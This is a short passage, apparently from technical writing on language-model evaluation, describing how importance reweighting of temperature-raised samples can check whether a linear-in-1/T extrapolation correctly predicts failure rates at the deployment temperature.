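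Reweighting can also test the acceleration law. When answers are only one or a few tokens long, the weights are even enough that reweighting the same samples the tester uses for extrapolation gives an accurate failure rate at the deployment temperature. If a straight line in 1/T fails to predict that rate for short answers, where the law is most likely to hold, the tester has little reason to trust it for long ones.
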